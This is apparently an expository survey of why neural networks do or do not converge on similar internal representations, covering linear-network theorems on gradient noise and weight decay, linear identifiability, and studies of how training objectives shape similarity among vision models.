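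The network's only inputs are pixel positions, so the picture shows its entire behaviour, and each hidden neuron's activations also form a picture. In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears early and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the neurons form an irregular patchwork that becomes symmetric only at the output. Changing a single weight in the bred network could adjust the height of the mouth or make the skull wink, whereas doing so in the trained network only distorted the picture.

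A rotation of the hidden layer can make tidy features look messy, so Kumar and colleagues also recombined the neurons into their main directions of variation and changed the weights along random directions. The contrast remained. But their evidence consists of visual comparisons for three pictures, and one network in each pair came from selection by people, so it doesn't show whether two ordinary training runs would differ this much.

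### How training could select one representation

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, prove that training favours a single representation for one class of networks. This is a side effect of taking noisy steps of finite size, rather than a result of any of the three causes that Huh and colleagues proposed (task generality, capacity and simplicity).

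Their model is a linear network of any depth inside a larger system:

$$f(x) = M^{O}\,W_D\cdots W_1\,M^{I}\,x$$

Only the weights $W_1,\dots,W_D$ change during training. The fixed matrices $M^I$ and $M^O$ stand for whatever comes before and after the trained layers. To crudely model different media, each network receives its own version $Zx$ of the same data, where $Z$ can be any invertible matrix. The targets are $y = V^{*}x+\epsilon$, where the random noise $\epsilon$ is independent of $x$. Two networks may differ in depth, width, $M^I$, $M^O$ and $Z$, as long as both are wide enough to express the mapping $V^{*}$.

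The proof starts with the freedom already seen in networks A and B. One can insert an invertible matrix and its inverse between any two neighbouring layers without changing the output or the loss, so almost all of the best solutions have representations that disagree.

The second step concerns ordinary training in small random batches, known as stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Earlier work had found that SGD behaves approximately as if it minimised the loss plus a penalty on the size of the gradients. Up to a constant factor, the combined quantity is

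$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] + \eta\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla \ell\rVert^2$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $\eta$ is the step size. Roughly speaking, noisy targets keep pulling on the weights even at the best solution. The pulls cancel on average, but each step still jolts the weights, and over many steps they drift to places where the jolts are smaller. Among solutions with equal loss, the penalty alone decides. If both targets have noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared gradient is $32\sigma^2$ for network A and $50\sigma^2$ for network B, so SGD should prefer A. (The ratio is the same as for weight noise, because the two calculations involve the same terms here.)

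The third step is a balance condition. If the weights coming into a hidden neuron are multiplied by $s$ and the outgoing weights are divided by $s$, the squared gradient of the incoming weights is divided by $s^2$ and that of the outgoing weights is multiplied by $s^2$. The sum of the two squared gradients has exactly one minimum, where they are equal. For the first hidden neuron of network B, the squared gradient is $2\sigma^2$ for the incoming weight and $32\sigma^2$ for the outgoing one. Halving the incoming weight and doubling the outgoing one brings both squared gradients to $8\sigma^2$ and turns B into A.

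The same argument for mixtures of neurons gives a condition on the whole hidden layer $h$:

$$\mathbb{E}[hh^{\top}] \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_h\ell\,(\nabla_h\ell)^{\top}\big]$$

The activations must vary most in the directions in which the error signals reaching them also vary most. Ziyin and Chuang combine this with the requirement that the network solve the task, and obtain

$$h = c\,R\,\sqrt{S}\,E_r\,\Sigma_x^{-1/2}x, \qquad \text{where}\quad \sqrt{\Sigma_\epsilon}\,V^{*}\sqrt{\Sigma_x} = E_l\,S\,E_r$$

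Here $\Sigma_x$ and $\Sigma_\epsilon$ are the covariances of the data and the noise, and the equation on the right splits a matrix into a rotation, a set of stretches $S$ and another rotation. The scale $c$ and the rotation $R$ can differ between networks, but neither affects CKA. The matrices $M^I$, $M^O$ and $Z$ and the layer number no longer appear. Every hidden layer of one network therefore has a CKA of exactly 1 with every hidden layer of the other.

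The theorem concerns the best solution of the penalised loss and doesn't prove that SGD reaches it. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) first presented the theorem in *Neural Thermodynamics*, and their experiments suggest that training can come close to this solution. They trained two six-layer networks on MNIST and scrambled the second network's pixels with a random matrix. All pairs of layers became almost perfectly aligned, both in linear networks and in networks with a smooth nonlinear function (tanh). On this view, perfect agreement is the default, and we need to explain why real networks fall short of it.

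### Six ways to lose the agreement

Ziyin and Chuang list six such explanations.

**Weight decay**, which many training runs use, keeps weights small by adding the sum of all squared weights to the loss. Suppose a second network does the same copying task but receives the first input multiplied by 4, perhaps because someone recorded it in different units. The network then has to multiply that input by ¼. Under weight decay, each of the two layers multiplies it by ½, so the hidden layer becomes $(2x_1, x_2)$. This is the hidden layer of network B, which has a CKA of 0.86 to A. The gradient penalty would instead have given both inputs equal scale in the hidden layer and restored full agreement. A network usually can't balance the sizes of its weights, as weight decay does, while also balancing the sizes of its gradients, as the gradient penalty does.

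**Gradient flow** is an idealised form of training on the full dataset with infinitely small steps. It has no jolts and hence no gradient penalty. In a linear network, it preserves the difference

$$W_{i+1}^{\top}W_{i+1} - W_iW_i^{\top}$$

from the first moment of training to the last. For network A the difference is 0. For network B, its entry for the first neuron is ¼ − 4 = −3.75. A run that starts with B's difference can never reach A, however long it trains. The final representation keeps a permanent trace of the initial weights, which SGD would gradually erase.

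**Transformed labels** have an effect that transformed inputs do not. Suppose the second network's first target is measured in units half as large, which doubles both the target and its noise. The selected hidden layer is then proportional to $(2x_1, x_2)$, and CKA with A falls to 0.86 again. With squared error, doubling a target counts its errors four times as heavily. Two networks with the same data and the same information in their targets can thus diverge because their objectives weight errors differently, and real objectives often differ by much more than a choice of units. In another simplified model, Shi and colleagues prove that two contrastive objectives lead to the same order of distances but to different distances.

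**Saddle points and local minima** can stop a network before it reaches the best solution. At a saddle point the slope is zero, although the loss would still fall in some direction. A linear network at a saddle point has learned only part of the task. For example, a copying network that has learned only the first input has the hidden layer $(x_1, 0)$. Its CKA is 0.71 with A and 0 with a network that has learned only the second input. Local minima, where the loss rises in every direction, matter less here because sufficiently wide linear networks have none that are worse than the best solution. Nonlinear networks can have these worse minima.

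**Differing data** means that each source contains something that the other lacks. If one network receives $x + z^A$ and the other $x + z^B$, and the targets do not depend on $x$ alone, training can lead each network to encode information that the other never receives. Ziyin and Chuang treat this consequence as obvious and give no separate proof. The matrix $Z$ in the main theorem is invertible, so it can model sources that present the same information in different forms, but not a caption that leaves out most of the picture.

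The **edge of stability** is a limit on how sharply curved a solution can be. Near a minimum with curvature $\lambda$ in some direction, each step multiplies the remaining distance in that direction by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the step size. If $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$, the steps overshoot by more each time and training cannot settle. The solution that the gradient penalty favours may exceed this limit, in which case SGD has to stop somewhere else, at a point that depends on the step size and the data. In the copying task, the total curvature at the favoured solution is about 2.3 times that of the flattest solution if the noise in one target has 100 times the variance of the noise in the other, and about 18 times if it has 10,000 times the variance.

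Only some of these exceptions have been put to a test in trained networks:

| What breaks the agreement | Condition it mainly concerns | Evidence from trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Training settings, though it also adds a term to the objective | Alignment disappeared under strong weight decay in the two-layer networks of Ziyin and colleagues |
| Gradient flow | Early training | Shi and colleagues found a modest effect in the last layers of image classifiers |
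| Transformed labels | Training objective | None when the proof appeared |
| Saddle points and local minima | Early training | None reported with the proof |
| Differing data | Shared information | Ziyin and Chuang cite experiments on unique information that agree |
| Edge of stability | Training settings | Ziyin and colleagues tested the predicted curvature but not its effect on alignment |

A footnote to the proof adds a seventh exception, which may be the most important for real networks. The balance condition leads to one shared solution only if a network's remaining errors are independent of its input. The errors in the model meet this condition because they are pure noise. Real networks make larger errors on some inputs, such as blurred photographs or rare words, so the proof does not hold for these networks.

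### When equal predictions force agreement

There is a setting in which equal outputs do force a kind of agreement, whatever the training procedure. Classifiers and language models usually compute the probability of an answer $y$ from the last hidden layer $f(x)$ and a weight vector $g(y)$ for that answer:

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^{\top}g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)^{\top}g(y')\big)}$$

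Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider two models of this form that assign exactly the same probabilities. Take any two answers $a$ and $b$. The logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is $(g(a)-g(b))^{\top}f(x)$, since the sum in the denominator cancels. The two models must agree on this number:

$$\big(g_1(a)-g_1(b)\big)^{\top}f_1(x) = \big(g_2(a)-g_2(b)\big)^{\top}f_2(x)$$

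If the last layer has $M$ neurons, choose $M$ such pairs of answers and collect the differences as the columns of two matrices, $L_1$ and $L_2$. Then $L_1^{\top}f_1(x) = L_2^{\top}f_2(x)$. If both matrices are invertible, one representation is a fixed linear transformation of the other:

$$f_1(x) = (L_1^{\top})^{-1}L_2^{\top}f_2(x)$$

Invertibility requires at least $M+1$ different answers, where $M$ is the number of neurons in the last layer. A language model with 768 neurons in its last layer and tens of thousands of possible next words can easily meet this condition. An image classifier with ten classes can meet it only if its last layer has at most nine neurons.

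The theorem covers only the last hidden layer, and it requires identical probabilities for every input, which no two separately trained models have. It also allows the two representations to differ by any invertible linear transformation, including the stretch that separates network A from network B. Two models that meet its conditions can therefore still have a low CKA and different neighbours.

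Roeder and colleagues tested how closely real models approach the ideal, using a form of canonical correlation analysis that is unaffected by linear transformations. In small networks trained to match image patches, similarity rose with more training, data and neurons. Across four sizes of the language model GPT-2, the last layer was more similar between models than three earlier layers were, although the theorem doesn't strictly apply to these models because they differ in width. Usama and Chang found late layers to be the least similar, but they measured CKA on models from different developers. Both findings could be right if late layers contain much the same information, stretched differently in each model.

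### Weight decay can also restore agreement

Shi and colleagues prove a related theorem about linear autoencoders, in which an encoder $E$ compresses an input into fewer numbers and a decoder $W$ reconstructs the input from them. Any invertible change to $E$ leaves the reconstruction the same if $W$ undoes it, as with networks A and B.

Under gradient flow, the quantity $EE^{\top}-W^{\top}W$ keeps its initial value throughout training. Each of its eigenvalues $\lambda$, which measure the imbalance between encoder and decoder in one direction, fixes one squared stretch in the final representation:

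$$f(\lambda) = \frac{\lambda+\sqrt{\lambda^2+4}}{2}$$

Perfect balance ($\lambda = 0$) gives a squared stretch of 1. An imbalance of 3.75 gives a squared stretch of 4, which is the doubling in network B. Two independent random starts almost never have matching imbalances, so the CKA between the two runs stays below 1. More data cannot fix this, because the stretches depend only on the starting weights. Given enough data, though, the runs do come to keep the same directions of the input.

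With weight decay, however, two runs on the same data arrive at the same representation up to rotation, because weight decay removes the influence of the initial weights. Ziyin and Chuang list weight decay among the things that destroy agreement, but their result concerns networks that receive the same information in different forms. The solution reached under weight decay depends on the form of the inputs, so these networks end up with different representations. Weight decay should therefore make two copies of an image classifier more alike, and perhaps make an image model and a language model less alike.

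In experiments with linear autoencoders, Shi and colleagues counted two runs as agreeing if their CKA was at least 0.99. Under plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs agreed at any sample size, and none of 500 agreed even when training used the exact statistics of an unlimited sample. With weight decay, pairs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples upwards. Small initial weights had the same effect, since they leave little imbalance to preserve.

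The theory only partly predicted how nonlinear image classifiers behaved. Shi and colleagues trained networks whose last two layers were linear and compared the nine numbers passed between those layers. With weight decay and 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on distances. When the last layers followed gradient flow, the imbalance left over from the start of training made runs differ modestly more. Several predictions failed. For example, Shi and colleagues expected unreliable agreement without weight decay, but all 96 pairs agreed on neighbours with 250,000 images.

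Momentum, which is often added to gradient descent and carries part of each step over into the next, created a larger imbalance than gradient flow had preserved. It moved the runs further apart, and weight decay removed the extra difference in distances. This fits poorly with the idea that ordinary training drifts towards one shared representation by itself, but hardly refutes it, since Ziyin and Chuang's theorem concerns the end point of very long training with small steps.

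### How far do linear models speak for real ones?

Linear models are most useful for disproving general claims. Networks A and B are a counterexample to the claim that equal behaviour implies equal representations, and one autoencoder is a counterexample to the claim that more data always makes the representations from two runs more similar. Positive results about linear models are harder to extend to nonlinear networks, because they rely on properties that nonlinear networks may lack.

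Symmetry is one such feature. In a linear network, the next layer can undo any invertible matrix applied to a layer's output. In a network of ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their summed input is negative, it can generally undo only a reordering of the neurons and a positive rescaling of each one. The balance argument still applies to the rescaling, but it only equalises the gradients of each neuron and does not determine how neurons are mixed. Attention layers, which language models use to relate words to one another, are closer to the linear case because they contain a product of two weight matrices with the full symmetry. Ziyin and Chuang note that their matrix balance condition holds there too. This does not prove that the representations agree, since the later steps of the proof depend on other features of the linear model.

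The perfect theorem also implies that all hidden layers are equivalent, because the middle layers only rotate their input. This doesn't fit real deep networks, whose layers differ with depth. If all layers were alike, CKA could not have matched them by depth as reliably as it did for Kornblith and colleagues. The theorem can therefore hardly explain why two networks build up similar features step by step.

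The tests on nonlinear networks are not conclusive either. The tanh function is almost linear for small inputs, so the tanh networks on MNIST were a fairly easy test. Ziyin and colleagues also compared large vision models trained on ImageNet and found clearly positive but incomplete alignment, stronger in later layers. They used raw CKA on 300 images, fewer than the neurons in a layer, so chance may account for part of the score.

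## Does the training objective decide which networks come to resemble each other?

Studies, mostly of vision models, suggest that the training objective affects which networks come to resemble each other, mainly in the later layers, but few of them have changed the objective while holding everything else fixed. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, capable networks converge whatever their objective. Theory gives some reason to doubt this, because in linear networks changing only the units of the targets can lower CKA, a measure of representational similarity, and the objectives of real networks differ by far more than that.

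### Similar models and consistent similarities

Two networks might represent raccoons alike and sunflowers differently, yet researchers usually compare networks on one collection of images and treat the score as a property of the networks. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, by Laure Ciernik and colleagues, examines how far such scores depend on the images. They computed linear CKA for every pair of 64 pretrained vision models on each of 23 image collections, which gave 2,016 scores per collection. They then checked how well the scores on one collection predict the scores on another.

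Let $s_1(p)$ be the CKA of model pair $p$ on the first dataset and $s_2(p)$ its CKA on the second. Similarity consistency is the Pearson correlation between the two lists of scores:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_p \big(s_1(p)-\bar s_1\big)\big(s_2(p)-\bar s_2\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_p \big(s_1(p)-\bar s_1\big)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_p \big(s_2(p)-\bar s_2\big)^2}}$$

The bars denote averages over all pairs. For a single group of models, such as the self-supervised ones, the sums include only pairs from that group.

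High consistency is easy to confuse with high similarity. Suppose there are three models, P, Q and R, and two datasets, one of flowers and one of street scenes. Here are two invented sets of results:

| Pair | Case 1: flowers | Case 1: streets | Case 2: flowers | Case 2: streets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| P and R | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Q and R | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

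Consistency measures whether a finding about which models are most alike carries over to other images, regardless of how alike the models are overall. In case 1 the models are not very similar, and they are even less similar on street scenes, but the consistency is exactly 1 because every score falls by the same amount. In case 2 every pair is highly similar on both datasets, but the consistency is −1 because the most similar pair on flowers is the least similar on street scenes.

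Ciernik and colleagues used raw CKA without null calibration, but on up to 10,000 images per dataset. With 10,000 images, two unrelated representations with an effective dimension of 500 would score only about 0.05, so chance inflates the scores much less here than in studies with a thousand images or fewer.

### What 64 vision models have in common

The sample contained 30 supervised, 20 self-supervised and 14 image-text models, with 12 million to 1.4 billion weights each. Some datasets cover many kinds of object, as ImageNet does. Others cover a single kind, such as flowers, pets or aircraft, and a few consist of satellite pictures, medical images or textures.

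Across all pairs of datasets, the average consistency was 0.756 (standard deviation 0.124), so the scores on one dataset account for a little under 60% of the variation in the scores on another. The absolute scores carried over less well. Pairs of models with a very high or very low average similarity scored about the same on every dataset, while those in the middle range varied a lot. Ciernik and colleagues' conclusion that similarities "rarely transfer" between datasets fits the absolute scores, but the ranking of pairs does mostly transfer.

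The three objectives gave quite different results:

| Objective | Similarity within the group | Consistency across datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Image-text | Highest overall, especially on everyday photographs | Lower than for self-supervised models |
| Self-supervised | Lower than for image-text models on most datasets, but high on satellite and tissue images | Highest, even when paired with models from the other groups |
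| Supervised | Depends strongly on the dataset: high on pets, low on ImageNet | Lowest of the three |

Similarity scores were least predictable when an image-text model was paired with a supervised one. For these pairs, similarity on one broad dataset predicted similarity on another fairly well, but it was a poor predictor for datasets with a single kind of object. For pairs of self-supervised models, whether a dataset was broad or narrow made little difference, with aircraft as the main exception.

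Architecture mattered much less than the training objective. Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, were about as consistent as Transformers, which relate patches of the image to one another. Comparisons between the two kinds were slightly less consistent than comparisons within each. Models of similar size gave somewhat more consistent scores than models of very different sizes. The amount of training data seemed to have little effect, although its effect was hard to isolate.

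The choice of test images had a large effect. Consistency was higher between datasets of the same type than between different types. Scores on the aircraft pictures and two medical datasets predicted almost nothing about scores on the other datasets. A study that compares models only on everyday photographs could therefore report convergence that does not extend to X-rays or microscope slides.

The ranking of objectives also depends partly on the measure. Ciernik and colleagues repeated the analysis with a version of CKA that gives weight only to very close inputs. The objective still had the greatest influence, but pairs of supervised models were now more consistent than pairs of image-text models. They suspect that labels for thousands of fine categories force a network to encode the details that separate very close inputs. A rank correlation of distances, another global measure, gave the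 same pattern as linear CKA.

### Equal accuracy without similar representations

Huh and colleagues argued that competent models resemble one another. Ciernik and colleagues tested a related claim on each dataset, that models with similar representations perform similarly. They fitted a linear classifier to every model's representation, measured its accuracy and correlated the accuracy gap between each pair of models with the pair's CKA. If the claim is right, this correlation should be clearly negative.

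Whether accurate models represent images similarly depends on the dataset. They did on most datasets with a single kind of object, though not on a collection of house numbers. For flowers and pets, hardly any two models did well while representing the images differently. On ImageNet, the most widely used benchmark in the field, the correlation between accuracy and similarity was the weakest of all 23 datasets, and many pairs of models combined high accuracy with low similarity. The correlation was also weak on the satellite and medical datasets.

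Their explanation is that networks can solve broad datasets in more ways. In a varied collection, one network can recognise a boat partly by the water around it, while another relies on the shape of the hull. There are fewer ways to tell one species of flower from another. In line with this, a dataset of everyday objects behaved more like a narrow one when its pictures were cropped tightly around the object, which removes most of the background. But the study did not measure how much context each dataset contains. Some of the models had also trained on ImageNet, and could have learned features that work only on that dataset.

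Accuracy and similarity should diverge somewhat, because a linear classifier can undo the kind of stretch that made the two small copying networks described earlier dissimilar. The accuracy gap is also an imperfect test of the original hypothesis, because two equally bad models also have a gap of zero. The pairs of accurate but dissimilar models on ImageNet are stronger evidence against the hypothesis.

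### Is the objective really the cause?

The 64 models are a sample of what laboratories had published, so their objectives were not assigned at random. The objective was closely tied to the training data. All the models trained on the largest collections were image-text models, and all those trained on ImageNet-21k, a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 categories, were supervised. No image-text model had trained on ImageNet. The high similarity among image-text models could therefore come from their captions, from the hundreds of millions of web pictures they trained on, or from both.

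The comparison between supervised and self-supervised models is more reliable. Sixteen of the 20 self-supervised models and about two thirds of the supervised ones learned from the same 1,000-class version of ImageNet, so differences in data cannot easily explain the whole gap in consistency between the groups. The groups are not entirely distinct, though, because the supervised one includes several versions of BEiT, a model that first learns by filling in hidden parts of images and only later trains on labels. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (Chung and Kim, 2026) counts BEiT among the models that learn by filling in hidden parts.

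Ciernik and colleagues offer three explanations for the consistency of self-supervised models, and favour the one that labels and captions tie a network to particular categories. On this account, the network's features fit images that contain those categories but behave unpredictably on other images, whereas a network that never learned categories treats all images more evenly.

The self-supervised models may also have looked more consistent because the layers were not comparable. Ciernik and colleagues used the layer just before the classifier in supervised models, the image encoder's output in image-text models and usually the pooled features in self-supervised models. In a supervised ResNet, the pooled features feed straight into the classifier. Many self-supervised methods add further layers during training and discard them afterwards, so the pooled features are further from the objective.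 If representations become more specialised close to the objective, this difference alone would make the self-supervised models look more consistent. They left this for later work to test.

The third explanation is that self-supervised objectives are a very mixed group. Some of these models learned to reassemble jigsaw puzzles of image pieces, some to detect how far a picture had been rotated, and others to match different views. This could raise the consistency for purely statistical reasons. Suppose each score is the sum of a stable part, which is the same on every dataset, and an independent part that changes with the dataset. The correlation between two datasets is then

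$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{stable}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{stable}}+\sigma^2_{\text{dataset}}}$$

If the stable parts of the scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 and the remaining parts 0.05, the correlation is 0.9. If the models in a group are more uniform, and the standard deviation of the stable parts is also 0.05, the correlation drops to 0.5, even though each score is as reliable as before. Image-text models all have high similarities to one another, so this effect may reduce their consistency. It is less likely to explain the result for supervised models, whose similarities clearly change from one dataset to the next.

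As a control, Ciernik and colleagues picked six reference models, a ResNet-50 and a large vision Transformer for each of the three objectives, and measured how consistently each model's similarities to a whole group carried over between datasets. For all six, including the supervised and image-text ones, similarities to the self-supervised group were the most consistent. Architecture and size are therefore unlikely to have produced the main result. The control does not rule out the third explanation, because the self-supervised group is just as mixed when the reference model is a classifier. It also does not control for training data, since the image-text reference models were still trained on captioned web pictures.

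A smaller test kept the objective fixed and changed the data. It used four convolutional designs, each available in versions trained on ImageNet and on Places365, a collection of scenes such as kitchens and beaches. The models trained on scenes had more consistent similarities. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that a narrow training set allows fewer solutions, so the models may have converged on something specialised rather than a general picture of the world. But four models form only six pairs, so each correlation is based on six points. They also cite Conwell and colleagues (2024), who found that training data was a key driver of similarity, potentially more important than the objective. The results from Ciernik and colleagues don't contradict this, because their main sample left out models trained on specialised data.

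### Comparing objectives on the same training data

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, removed the largest confounder by choosing 35 vision models that had all trained on the 1,000-class ImageNet. They sorted the models into families by architecture and objective, such as supervised convolutional networks and self-supervised Transformers. For each similarity measure, they then computed how far apart the families were:

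$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{within}}-\mu_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\sigma^2_{\text{within}}+\sigma^2_{\text{between}}\right)}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the similarities between models, either within the same family or across different families. A $d'$ of 2 means that the average similarity within families is two typical standard deviations higher than the average across families.

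| Measure | How it may transform one representation to fit the other | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of distance tables | Not at all | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | Not at all | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | By pairing up neurons | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | By rotation | 2.96 |
| Linear prediction | By any linear map | 2.09 |
| Canonical correlation, two variants | By a linear map on each side | 1.55 and 1.02 |

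Models of different families clearly differed on every measure, though by very different amounts. The distance tables, CKA and soft matching reliably distinguished even supervised from self-supervised convolutional networks, so the training method still measurably affects their representations when the data are held constant.

The most flexible measures were the worst at telling the families apart. One plausible explanation is that networks with different objectives extract much the same information but stretch and arrange it differently, as the two copying networks did. Wu and colleagues leave this open, because these measures may be too insensitive to detect real differences.

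Wu and colleagues also asked whether the training objective or the architecture has more influence, and the answer depended on the method. Grouping the models by their distance tables alone roughly separated convolutional networks from Transformers. But they put more weight on a method that combines all the measures. It links each model to its five most similar models under each measure, then repeatedly strengthens the links that several measures support and weakens the rest. In the combined result, self-supervised ResNets were closer to self-supervised Transformers than to supervised ResNets.

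Wu and colleagues describe this as the training method overriding architecture, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the procedure is designed to sharpen groups, so its $d'$ of 12.42 doesn't show that the families are three times as distinct as they are under CKA. Second, masked autoencoders, which are self-supervised models that learn by reconstructing hidden parts of an image, did not cluster with the other self-supervised models. They clustered with ConvNeXt and Swin, two designs that mix features of convolutional networks and Transformers, so two self-supervised objectives can evidently differ as much from each other as either does from supervised training.

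### The objective acts mostly on late layers

All of this evidence comes from layers near the end of the network, where the objective probably matters most. Lu and colleagues report that Grigg and colleagues (2021) found supervised and self-supervised networks strikingly similar in their intermediate layers but different in their final ones. The supervised network's final layers separated the classes, while the self-supervised network's final layers gave similar vectors to altered versions of the same image.

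This is plausible because early layers detect edges and textures that almost any visual task requires, while the last layers have to produce the output that the training objective requires. Architecture may instead have more effect on early layers. In another study that the survey describes, convolutional networks and Transformers differed in early layers and became more alike in later ones. A comparison restricted to final layers, such as the 64-model study, may therefore overstate the influence of the objective and understate that of the architecture.

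Work on speech gives similar results to the work on vision. According to Lu and colleagues, one study of speech models found that the objective affected similarity more than the architecture did. A later study, by Huo and Dunbar (2025), compared HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, two speech models that learn from unlabelled recordings. HuBERT learns to classify short stretches of sound, whereas wav2vec 2.0 learns to pick the right one out of several candidates. The difference between their representations came from HuBERT's practice of grouping its own activations into new labels and training on them again, several times over, rather than from these different tasks. In such comparisons, "objective" often refers to the whole training procedure, not only the loss.

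### Changing nothing but the labels

The cleanest way to isolate the objective is to keep the images, the architecture and the training settings, and to change only what the network has to predict. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, did this by varying the number of categories. They created the coarse labels as follows:

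1. Take a pretrained network, such as CLIP, and compute its vector for every ImageNet picture.
2. Find the direction in which these vectors vary most.
3. Split the pictures at the median along that direction, which gives two classes.
4. Split them again along the direction with the next greatest variation, which gives four classes, and continue up to 64.

They then trained new networks from scratch on these labels, and others on the usual 1,000 categories. Only the labels and the size of the output layer differed. For the main architecture, a fairly simple convolutional network, they repeated each run with three random seeds.

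Each network was scored on how well its table of distances matched brain recordings from people and macaques, and on how well it matched people's judgments of which objects look alike. Networks that had learned eight classes matched the higher visual areas of the brain at least as well as networks that had learned 1,000. They matched the similarity judgments considerably better, coming closer for 82% of 1,854 kinds of object, and they outscored every pretrained model in the comparison, including CLIP. Even networks trained on 10,000 images with coarse labels beat a 1,000-class network trained on about a million.

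Coarse training does not appear to produce the usual representation with the fine detail removed. Mehta and Bonner tested this by keeping only the few main directions of variation in each network. If the coarse network had learned a reduced version of the fine one, the two should then have scored alike, but they did not. In projections of the representations, the broad classes overlapped in a network trained on 1,000 categories but lay well apart in one trained on four.

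The basis for the classes mattered as well as their number. Networks trained on labels from raw pixel values, which mainly reflect brightness and colour, matched the brain less well than an untrained network did. Labels derived from CLIP may pass on some of what CLIP had learned, so Mehta and Bonner also defined eight classes by hand, based on whether a thing is natural or artificial, large or small, and indoors or outdoors. Networks trained on these classes matched the human brain data as well as the 1,000-class network did, and matched the similarity judgments better, but they did slightly worse than the networks trained on CLIP labels.

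These scores compare networks with people and monkeys, not with one another. Different scores can still show that the objective changed the representation, because two networks with identical tables of distances would match any third system equally well. But the scores do not measure how much the coarsely and finely trained networks differ. Nor do they show whether coarsely trained networks resemble each other more than finely trained ones do, which research on convergence could test next.

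Huh and colleagues proposed that networks converge partly because more demanding tasks leave them fewer ways to differ. Separating 1,000 categories is harder than separating eight, but it moved the networks away from human similarity judgments. This suggests that making a task harder can lead to a different representation, not just a more exact version of the same one. It doesn't refute the proposal, since networks may converge towards something other than human judgments.

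### A loss constrains only what it depends on

Why should different objectives leave different traces at all? Chung and Kim give a simple account. If a small change $\delta$ in the input shifts the representation from $z$ to approximately

$$z + J\delta,$$

the matrix $J$ describes how the network responds to small changes. Training can influence $J$ only through its effect on the loss $L$, which to first order is

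$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\,J\,\delta.$$

If a change in the input moves the representation in a direction that does not affect the loss, training does not directly strengthen or weaken that response. The classification loss depends on directions that separate the classes, and the image-text loss on directions that correspond to captions. Responses in other directions depend on factors such as the architecture or the initial weights. Some self-supervised objectives also penalise correlations between neurons, so they constrain many more directions.

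Chung and Kim compared 26 vision models on a test of matching pictures by which shape was in which position, regardless of colour. Barlow Twins, whose objective penalises correlations between the dimensions of its output, chose correctly in 44.6% of cases, and a version of CLIP in 13.8%. Yet both scored 0.91 on a common measure of how evenly a representation spreads over its directions. Across all 26 models, such measures barely predicted performance on the test. The number of independent directions a model responded to was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.69.

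This is only indirect evidence about convergence, because the summaries describe one network at a time. The architecture also varied with the objective, and the three best models were the only ResNet-50s in the sample. Still, the argument helps explain why networks with different objectives can look alike on one measure but behave differently when the input changes.

### The same order, but different distances

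Objectives can also lead to different representations when each one fully determines how similar the representations of any two images are. Shi and colleagues prove this for two contrastive objectives that learn from paired images, such as two views of one photograph. Their proof assumes an idealised world with a finite number of images.

Let $P(x)$ be the frequency of image $x$. The world has a table of true similarities $K(x,x')$, which equals 1 when the two images are the same. The partner of $x$ is image $x'$ with probability

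$$p(x'\mid x) = \frac{P(x')\,e^{K(x,x')/t}}{Z}$$

The temperature $t$ determines how strongly partners tend to be similar, and the theorem assumes that the constant $Z$ is the same for every image. The ratio

$$r(x,x') = \frac{p(x'\mid x)}{P(x')} = \frac{e^{K(x,x')/t}}{Z}$$

then says how much more often two images occur as partners than they would by chance. Both objectives learn from this ratio, but they use it differently.

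The first objective, InfoNCE, trains the network to pick the true partner out of a set of random images. The network does this best when the dot product of two vectors, divided by $t$, equals the logarithm of $r$ plus a constant. The logarithm cancels the exponential, so once all vectors have length one, the learned similarities are exactly $K$.

The second objective is the spectral contrastive loss. It rewards large dot products between partners and penalises the squares of dot products between random images:

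$$-2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{partners}}\big[f(x)^{\top}f(x')\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{random}}\big[(f(x)^{\top}f(x'))^2\big]$$

Setting the derivative to zero for each pair of images gives $f(x)^{\top}f(x') = r(x,x')$, so this network learns the ratio itself rather than its logarithm. Rescaling the vectors $f(x)$ to length one gives similarities of $e^{(K-1)/t}$.

For vectors of length one, the squared distance is $2$ minus twice the similarity. If $D_A$ is a squared distance in the InfoNCE network and $D_B$ the corresponding one in the spectral network, then

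$$D_B = 2\left(1-e^{-D_A/(2t)}\right)$$

With $t = 0.5$, for instance, three pairs of images would have these squared distances:

| Pair of images | InfoNCE network | Spectral network |
|---|---|---|
| Very similar | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Moderately similar | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| Dissimilar | 2.00 | 1.73 |

The order must be the same in both columns because $D_B$ rises whenever $D_A$ does. The two networks therefore give every image the same nearest neighbours and have the same minimum spanning tree. But the largest squared distance is ten times the smallest in the first network and less than five times the smallest in the second. More data would not raise their CKA to 1, since each network has already learned its own objective perfectly. Giving both networks the same objective would remove the difference. Lowering the temperature of InfoNCE only multiplies all its squared distances by a constant, which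 does not change CKA.

If real networks differed only in this way, it would explain why they share neighbours more than distances.

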